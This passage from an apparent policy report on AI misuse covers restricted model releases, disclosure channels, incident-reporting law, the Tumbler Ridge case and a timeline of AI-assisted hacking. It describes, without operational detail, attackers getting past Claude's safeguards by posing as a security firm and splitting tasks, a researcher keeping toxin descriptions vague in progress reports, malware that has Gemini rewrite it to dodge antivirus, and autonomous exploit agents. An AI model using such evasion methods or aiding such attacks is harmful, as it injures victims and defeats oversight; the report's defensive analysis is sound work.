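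With losses in the trillions, however, almost any measure passes, so the rule does little to help a company choose between them. Comparing how much of the loss each measure would prevent for its cost is more useful. One company's restriction may prevent far less than a tenth of the loss, because users can switch to another company. If it prevents only a thousandth, the threshold in the example rises to about 7%.

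Anthropic published five cases of research with both beneficial and harmful uses. This report has already described two of them, the covert platform for life scientists and the work on bird flu. In the third, a customer of an account reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the researchers said their aims were largely medical. One of them told Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports.

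Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. It takes the cases as evidence that research programmes linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls, but says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases are therefore of little use for estimating the probability of an attack, but they help to estimate how much a safeguard prevents. In the first two cases the filters worked, though the users turned to weaker or more permissive models. In the remaining cases the filters let most of the work through, largely because they were designed to target help with known weapons.

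Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in advanced research. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on their accounts and institutions. This would spare many legitimate scientists from refusals. But an institution's reputation is also an imperfect guide to intent, since the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional setting.

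### A head start for defenders

Restricting a model can also lengthen the adaptation buffer, which gives other people more time to prepare. Helen Toner, who proposed the term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

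A government that tried to keep a given ability from everyone forever would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone who owned enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She recommends lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and modestly delaying their spread, and using the time to strengthen defences.

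Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was an attempt to do this for software. About 50 organisations received the model through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic called a step towards giving defenders "a durable advantage". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. A bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. In June, the company began extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

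The flaws took much longer to fix than to find. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. People checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were real and serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

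The number of patches is low partly because of the early date, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic had also probably missed some patches that nobody announced. It reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, so the true average is probably longer. Users then have to install the patch. The timing condition applies to finding, patching and installing together, and AI had mainly sped up the finding. An adaptation buffer therefore protects people only if it leaves enough time to fix the flaws that are found.

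Benchmarks offer some evidence on whether the model was as exceptional as its restricted release implied. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On the earlier trend, this level of skill would have arrived in about November 2026, so a safeguard timed to that trend would have been about seven months late.

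The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also surged, with up to $100 million in credits from Project Glasswing alone. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This is still valuable when human attention is the bottleneck.

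Epoch AI's finding supports the decision to restrict the model, though not every claim about it. Attackers need to exploit flaws as well as find them, and the jump was largest in exploitation.

### What acting early costs

Early action can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Safeguards that block questions about dangerous viruses also block some of the scientists who develop vaccines against them. Anthropic has set up a programme that exempts security professionals from some of its hacking safeguards, because their legitimate work uses the same skills as an attack. These harms are easy to overlook because, unlike successful attacks, they don't make the news, and no incident database records a project that a scientist abandons after a refusal.

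Restricted access can also strengthen companies that are already large. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. Starting with them made sense because billions of people depend on their software. But they got better security before smaller competitors did, and Anthropic, a private company, chose who would benefit. The expansion in June reduced this problem, but Anthropic still decided who could join.

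A company that announces its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic refuses to release details and expects people to trust it. Epoch AI's analysis partly supports him on finding flaws, but his criticism does not cover the larger jump in exploiting them. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin replies to critics who thought his video about the model was too alarmist, and says he is "50/50" on the question.

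Some of Anthropic's secrecy is justified, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That secrecy makes independent testing before the announcement more important. If the public later concludes that a company exaggerated, it will be slower to believe the next warning, and that disbelief may do more harm than the original measure.

Government restrictions can do more harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that limits on what AI companies can release burden a tool's makers and ordinary users instead of criminals. One of their examples is encryption. The American government once restricted it because it would help criminals communicate in secret, imposing export controls and beginning a criminal investigation of a programmer who had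 released encryption software. Courts and later governments lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

People who feared encryption were right that criminals would use it, but they underestimated how much everyone else would gain from it. The basic rule should therefore count the benefits people would lose against a measure, even when these are hard to estimate. But a vague appeal to future benefits could defeat any precaution, so those who make it should say which uses the measure would block and for how long, since people would lose much less from a six-month delay than from a permanent ban.

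### Four false alarms in 88

Critics of precaution often argue that governments regularly overreact to minor or imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked this claim for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature on health and the environment, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called unnecessary regulation. They compared each case with current scientific evidence.

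They judged only four of the 88 to be genuine false alarms:

- the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- warnings that the sweetener saccharin caused cancer in people
- restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs
- the response to a maize disease, southern corn leaf blight, in the early 1970s

The danger was real in about a third of the cases, including acid rain, which had damaged sensitive forests even though some authors dismissed it. The evidence in another third was still too uncertain to judge. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation and measures that reduced one risk while creating another. The four false alarms mostly cost money, but the swine flu response also caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

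The low count of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave high confidence (at least 67%) that the suspected danger did not exist. They did not count undecided cases, although some may turn out to be false alarms. Among the cases they found to be either a real danger or a false alarm, roughly one in eight was a false alarm, instead of one in 22.

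In an opinion piece published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance attacked this definition and complained that the review treated the supposed danger of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as undecided, although the scare rested on very poor science. Hansen and Tickner actually cite the vaccine as an alarm that never led to regulation. But the example does show a weakness in the count. Frightened parents refused the vaccine and children caught dangerous diseases, so a false alarm did serious harm without any government measure. A public warning about AI could also do harm without a new law, for instance by persuading hospitals to avoid a useful tool.

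The review does not show that AI regulators can act on weak evidence and rarely be wrong. Its 88 cases came from critics' lists, so they are not a random sample of precautionary measures. Regulators have also often been slow to act, as the agency's own collections of ignored warnings show. If they usually waited for fairly strong evidence, they would have raised few false alarms. Acting sooner would prevent more harm but also lead to more mistakes. The review does give a reason to check whether the danger was real when someone cites a past overreaction as a reason to do nothing.

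### Preparing without a prediction

Some of these difficulties disappear if a measure works against many kinds of attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what controlling access can achieve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly urges more attention to adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do.

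Suppose there are ten possible harms, each with a 5% probability and a loss of $1 billion. A targeted measure that halves the expected loss from one of them prevents $25 million of expected loss (0.05 × $1 billion × 0.5). A general measure that prevents 5% of the loss from each of the ten also prevents $25 million (10 × 0.05 × $1 billion × 0.05). The two are equally valuable, but the targeted measure achieves nothing if attackers choose one of the other nine harms. The general measure is therefore the better choice for analysts who doubt they can predict which harm attackers will choose.

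Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedent from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools strengthened security. They admit that the early years of the internet were not smooth, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down major websites. For biology, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, both of which would help even against an attacker who had never used AI.

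They also rely on the need for hands-on laboratory skill as an obstacle to biological attacks. That obstacle is less certain now that researchers have traced many novices' failures to bad AI advice. Better incident response can restore a company's files after a ransomware attack, but it is less useful for harms that leave little to recover, such as deaths in an epidemic.

Resilience is slow to build, too. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect it because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, while a restriction needs only an order to a few AI companies. A hospital that waits for a specific warning before replacing its old computers will probably finish too late. This is a reason to begin before any warning, and to treat restricted releases as a way to gain a few extra months for work already under way. Toner warns that if AI advances very quickly,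 even a well-used buffer may be too short.

Prediction is still useful for deciding what to strengthen first, since nobody can strengthen everything at once. The hacking tests of 2026 were a stronger reason to treat software as urgent than a general wish for resilience. Project Glasswing also showed which part of software security needed money. By May, maintainers of open-source projects had more reports of serious flaws than they could handle. Paying more people to write and test patches would have helped them regardless of which AI model the next attacker used.

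## Passing warnings to those who can act

A provider can ban an account or tighten a filter, but most other remedies must come from someone else. A bank can hold a suspicious payment and a software maker can patch its program, but neither can see what people ask a chatbot. A warning that is correct, early and worth acting on can therefore achieve nothing if the provider doesn't share it.

### From detection to feedback

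Suppose a provider detects 40 accounts using its model to write phone scripts that persuade hospital help desks to reset employees' passwords. Its investigators first have to verify that this is misuse, since security firms write similar scripts to train hospital staff. Next they decide whom to warn, which affects what they disclose. Hospitals can change how they reset passwords, and for that they need the script but not the users' names. The police can look for the callers, but can do little without the names. Finally, hospitals need to tell the provider whether such calls arrived, or it won't learn whether its warning was right.

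A warning can fail at detection, verification, choice of recipient, disclosure or the recipient's response. If each step goes right 80% of the time, the whole chain works only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Each step also uses up lead time. Suppose the calls will begin in ten weeks. Verification takes two weeks, and finding the right contacts and getting legal approval takes three. The hospitals then need one week to decide and five to retrain their staff, so they finish a week late. A channel set up in advance could cut the three weeks to a few days, and the hospitals would finish before the calls begin.

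### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

The most detailed plan for such a channel is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It draws on interviews with 66 experts and on the computer security custom of telling a software maker about a flaw privately and allowing time for a patch before telling the public.

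A report is triggered by evidence that a model has a dual-use capability, which means it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks include substantially helping non-experts to make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The report can be made before anyone has misused the model, so it could come months before the first crime.

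The plan has three roles. "Finders" discover the capability, and may work for the developer, an outside evaluator or a government, or do independent research. They report to a coordinator, preferably a government office, which sorts the reports and forwards the important ones to "defenders". Defenders include government agencies, each leading a working group on one kind of risk, along with AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make synthetic DNA. If a threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the matter goes up to the President and the National Security Council.

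O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require developers of the most advanced models to report by set deadlines. They point to existing rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident and federal agencies one hour. They considered several organizations that could host the coordinator, and a shorter version published by the Federation of American Scientists places it in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

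Many of the experts complained, without prompting, that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. A company that can't tell what counts as dangerous may report everything to avoid blame, or report little for fear that the law won't protect it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a scheme that sorts software flaws into levels such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". This would help the coordinator set priorities, but the proposal leaves evaluators to decide which test results belong at which level. Several experts also feared that a system built to detect sudden jumps would miss a danger that grew in small steps.

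The plan's modest size is an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of them at first from five to ten companies, and budgeted about $8 million a year for an office of 15. At 1,000 reports a year, each employee would handle about 67. A duty to report every suspicious account would produce many more reports, since Anthropic's study of banned hackers alone covered 832 accounts, and those were only a selection.

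### What exists in 2026

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that discovers partway through training that its model is far better at hacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the finding, and agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

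Claude Mythos Preview was close to a real test of this scenario, but events went differently. Anthropic itself chose which organisations would get the model first. Hersman (2026) reports in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the government then forced the company to take down Mythos 5 and its safeguarded form, Fable 5, on 12 June. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying a narrow way around the safeguards had triggered it, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they played.

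Part of the missing structure now exists for software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). It asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them (the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). It also calls for a clearing house, but one for finding and fixing software flaws (ANSI, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026). In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers, including makers of open-weight models, share information about such flaws with the companies that run essential services (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*,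 2026).

CISA, the recipient in the imagined case, has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who think the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. A warning announced in Washington won't reach a small water company unless officials already know whom to call at the company.

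AI companies also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around safeguards; threats to models, such as attempts at unauthorised access; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members have exchanged collections of ways around safeguards and used what they learned to improve their own. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much is shared or how quickly.

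The agreement is unlikely to carry a warning like the one about the studio that ran the dating apps, because the studio did not break into Claude or reveal a new capability of catastrophic scale. The companies that most needed that warning were presumably app stores and payment firms, which are not members. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope keeps the information useful to the specialists who receive it. That is a fair reason to keep one channel narrow, but warnings about fraud then need another channel.

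Government institutes fill some of the gap between companies and the state. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute test models by agreement with their developers. In *After Mythos*, a newer IAPS memo, Rosen and Covino note that CAISI has no statutory authority and that its agreements seem to cover only models intended for release. A company may use its strongest model internally for some time before releasing it. Rosen and Covino want the Director of National Intelligence to combine CAISI's information with classified intelligence and pass the result to the agencies that can respond. The first IAPS proposal, two years earlier, was also for a central hub.

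Providers also need to receive some warnings. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists in its biology cases meant harm, but an intelligence service might know whether an institution works on weapons. Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would let companies and agencies exchange such information in secure facilities, starting with biology, where no established channel exists. Getting security clearances for company staff would be slow, and restricting access to American citizens would exclude many researchers. Her design therefore relies on a small group of people with clearances and on reports with the most sensitive details removed.

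All these arrangements depend on companies volunteering information. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing to be insufficient as companies have more to lose from being open.

### What the law requires companies to report

Three sets of rules require some reporting from developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directs reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after its signing in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive reports.

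| Rules | What triggers a report | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
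| RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

Most of these reporting duties apply only once harm has occurred. California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to injury or death, whereas the EU code treats the theft itself as a serious incident. California's main exception is that developers must report a deceptive model even if it has hurt nobody. SB 53 defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so ordinary fraud falls far below the threshold.

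Authorities learn about precursors more slowly. Signatories of the EU code give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and update it if they have reason to think those risks have grown. Large developers in California periodically send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* cites a proposal for a single reporting standard on internal use that would satisfy all three sets of rules.

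Experts disagree about whether the law should also require reports of near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels suit them better, because a broad duty would bury the important reports and make companies wary of sharing anything that might count as an incident. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the volume problem is real. A duty to report precursor capabilities, like the one IAPS proposed, would avoid most of it, since only a handful of companies test a limited number of models. For near misses in everyday use, a regular count by type would probably be more useful than thousands of separate notices.

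### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

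OpenAI's monitoring had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, more than seven months earlier, for signs of possible violent intentions, and the company banned the account. According to CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, staff considered telling the police but decided against it. OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only if the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it judged that this activity did not. Seek Your Sounds reports that the company was cautious because an unexpected police visit can itself be distressing.

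The people who made the decision seem to have disagreed about it. The law firm Edelson says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is not a neutral source, since it is campaigning for OpenAI to disclose more, but it attributes these details to press reports.

Canada's federal police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says that OpenAI met its officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged beforehand, but did not mention the account. It says the company asked for a police contact the following day. OpenAI did not find Van Rootselaar's second account, opened after the ban, until the police had published her name.

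In late February OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, listing immediate changes to its practice. The company said it would have informed the police if these changes had been in place in 2025, according to another CP24 (2026) report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

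British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting that will examine the part AI played (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). In September the province announced that it was suing OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police (statement carried by the Rossland Telegraph, 2026). Its attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code, which only the federal parliament can do, to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

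The American and European reporting rules would not have helped, even if they had all applied in June 2025. No harm had occurred, and a threat from one person falls far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

### Judging the decision of June 2025

Anyone who knows about the shooting will find the account more alarming than its reviewers did, because of hindsight bias. The reported disagreement among staff is better evidence, since it shows that some people saw a reason to call the police before they knew the outcome. To judge whether the others were careless, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally threatening that year, how many of them OpenAI referred to the police, and what their owners went on to do.

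OpenAI's statement that its new practice would have caught this case is weak evidence that the practice works, because the company wrote the new rules knowing which case they had to catch. A fairer test would apply the rules to every account OpenAI banned for violent content in 2025 and count how many people the police would have had to visit. Independent reviewers could do this without publishing any names.

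New evidence can also distort judgement of the old decision. In November 2026 a media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If the allegation is true, the model's safeguards failed seriously. But it bears on the decision not to call the police only if the reviewers could have read those chats in June 2025. Anything she wrote later, on the second account, raises the separate question of why OpenAI failed to recognise a user it had banned.

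The ban itself deserves more attention than it has received. Afterward, the company could no longer see what the person did on the first account, and it had told no one who could check on them. When a provider bans someone it considers too dangerous to keep as a customer but not dangerous enough to report, it leaves everybody with less information than if it had reported the person or kept the account open.

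A warning about one person has to name them, go to the police or another service that can reach them, and arrive within hours or days. Because dangerous users are so rare, most such warnings will be false unless the threshold for sending them is high, and each false one may send armed officers to an innocent person's home. A warning about a trend, such as more teenagers discussing attacks with chatbots, needs no names and can go to schools, health services and legislators while the evidence is still uncertain. A mistake there mostly wastes their time. Neither kind can replace the other, because police could not have used warnings about the trend to work out which house in Tumbler Ridge to visit, and legislators could have learned little from one well-judged referral about how common such cases are.

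### Objections to wider sharing

Privacy is the most obvious objection. Hersman would have companies send her centre only information about threats, such as suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and evidence of foreign misuse, and exclude logs that identify users. O'Brien and colleagues would have the coordinator collect only what it needs to forward a report. Both limits are workable for trends, but a prompt can reveal who wrote it even without a name, so someone has to check it before sending it.

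To protect people from wrongful suspicion, Hersman proposes barring agencies from using the shared data for law enforcement or to punish companies. This would protect a scientist whose legitimate questions look sinister, but it would also make the centre useless for a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the purpose of a warning would have been to involve the police. Referrals about individuals therefore need a separate route with its own threshold and human review. Providers could also publish how many people they refer each year and how many referrals the police found justified.

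Companies can be reluctant to share warnings because they fear that a government office will leak trade secrets or that an honest report will damage their reputation. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise that sharing information in good faith will not create liability, as in a 2015 American law on cyber threats. The promise should cover only the sharing, not what the company reports, or a negligent company could escape responsibility by reporting its own failure. Disclosure becomes harder once blame is at stake, as past disputes show. For example, OpenAI has gone to court against an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

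Other laws can make it risky for even a willing company to share warnings. Competitors who pool information risk breaking antitrust law, though Hersman notes that American authorities accepted in 2014 that well-designed sharing need not break it. She would reduce the risk further by combining anonymised data inside the centre instead of passing it between companies. Export controls are harder to work around, because sending a finding about weapons to the wrong recipient can be a crime, and she thinks Congress may have to change them. O'Brien and colleagues add that a researcher may break the law by checking whether a model's dangerous answer is correct, for example by making a controlled substance to test a recipe. A coordinator with legal authority could specify what finders may test and whom they may tell.

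Finally, a warning can help offenders. If a developer announces that its model can do something dangerous, others learn that it is possible and start looking for a way to do it. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore inform defenders first and the public later. The delay helps most when few people know about the danger and few can get a capable model. It helps much less with a scam already in use. The callers in the hospital example already know their script, so secrecy would mainly keep it from the help desks, and a public alert would reach many more help desks than any private list.

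## Reviewing past warnings: hacking and sexual deepfakes

The dispute over Tumbler Ridge concerns one decision about one account. Reviewing a long series of warnings could show whether early warning of AI misuse works more generally, but hindsight bias can distort such a review too. Hacking and sexual deepfakes are good subjects because people had published warnings about both by early 2018, and enough has happened since to check those warnings.

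### Rules for a fair review

A reviewer should use only information published before the event, because what investigators knew privately did not warn anyone else. Publication can take months. Google found an experimental malicious program called PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025 and described it five months later in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), so the lead time for most defenders began in November.

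The reviewer also has to count the warnings that did not come true. Suppose a threat team issues 20 warnings in a year and four come true, while two other serious attacks happen without any warning. The team foresaw four of the six attacks, but 16 of its 20 warnings failed. A fair review gives both figures, because a reviewer who looks only at the attacks or only at the warnings will find just one of them.

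It is often hard to decide whether a warning came true, so the reviewer should write down what would confirm each warning, and by when, before looking at what happened. Warnings that may have prevented the harm they described should have a separate category. If a software maker fixes a flaw because of a warning and no attack follows, the lack of an attack should not count against whoever gave the warning.

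### Scoring probabilities

When a forecaster gives a probability and a date, the reviewer can calculate a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a new kind of fraud will appear within a year and a 30% chance that a particular attack will. The fraud appears and the attack does not. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is their average, 0.065. Giving both events a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and giving both 100% would have scored 0.5.

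Because the gaps are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an attack has a 30% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²). Reporting 60% to get attention or zero to sound calm gives a worse expected score of 0.30.

The Brier score does not account for the stakes. When a catastrophe does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores almost the same as one who gave it no chance, but only the 5% forecast could have justified an expensive precaution. A good Brier score therefore shows that a forecaster is accurate, but not whether their warnings were useful.

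### Hacking, from faster work to agents

The first public findings on hacking were modest. In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts linked to state-backed hackers and reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. Microsoft, which had worked with OpenAI on the research, published a companion piece, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024).

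Google came to a similar conclusion about its Gemini models in January 2025. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini without finding any new techniques. Sandra Joyce, Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, later said the groups had used it "mostly for productivity gains".

A case published in August 2025 clearly went further. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent for large-scale extortion. There were at least 17 victims, including healthcare organisations, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands reached six figures, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. The criminal attacked all of them within one month. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a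 top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who thought such a campaign would once have needed a team of skilled people.

About three weeks after that report, Anthropic noticed the espionage group GTG-1002, and two months later it published the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic believes with high confidence that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes invented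 login details or claimed to have found secrets that were already public.

In the same month, Google described malicious programs that query an AI model while they run. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not detect it, and one version was meant to do this every hour. PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into anything, but Google called the technique "an early and significant indicator". A Russian state group had already used another such program, PROMPTSTEAL, to steal documents in Ukraine.

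Progress looked uneven at the time. Google wrote in November 2025 that attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity gains. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains, this time in reconnaissance, deception and malware development.

The next step concerned zero-day exploits, which attack unfixed flaws that the software's makers probably don't know about. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first one that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. It got past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals had planned to use it on many targets at once, but Google told the software's maker and may have stopped them.

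By September, agents were doing much of the work in several kinds of crime. Google found that one criminal used a group of agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in under six hours, CyberInsider reports. The agents ran on a victim's own cloud systems, corrected their errors without help and collected thousands of logins. Anthropic reported that associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 access tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. In another of Anthropic's cases, students at a Chinese university had Claude search for flaws around the clock and got more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

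At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave companies guidance on intrusions that use agent software made for security testing. Google's next report, in mid-November, described a server that a hacker had left exposed. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the server held a system called exploit_agent, which examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked computers that had not yet installed them. The operator did not have to direct each step. The server also held data stolen from victims.

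### How much time each signal gave

The table pairs each signal with a later event it could have warned of. The lead times are upper limits, because most of these events began before anyone reported them.

| Published | Signal | Later event | Lead time at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI finds that state-backed hackers gain little | One criminal extorts 17 organisations with an agent, reported August 2025 | 18 months |
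| January 2025 | Google finds mainly productivity gains | The same extortion | 7 months |
| August 2025 | Anthropic reports the extortion | GTG-1002, noticed in mid-September 2025 | 3 weeks |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports GTG-1002 | Criminals and lone activists use the same methods by August 2026 | 9 months |
| November 2025 | Google reports malware meant to rewrite itself | A Russian espionage group's agents rebuild detected malware by August 2026 | 9 months |
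| May 2026 | Google reports a zero-day exploit developed with AI | Agents find and exploit zero-days against real targets without human help | No case reported by September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Google reports a theft campaign built in under six hours | exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | 2 months |

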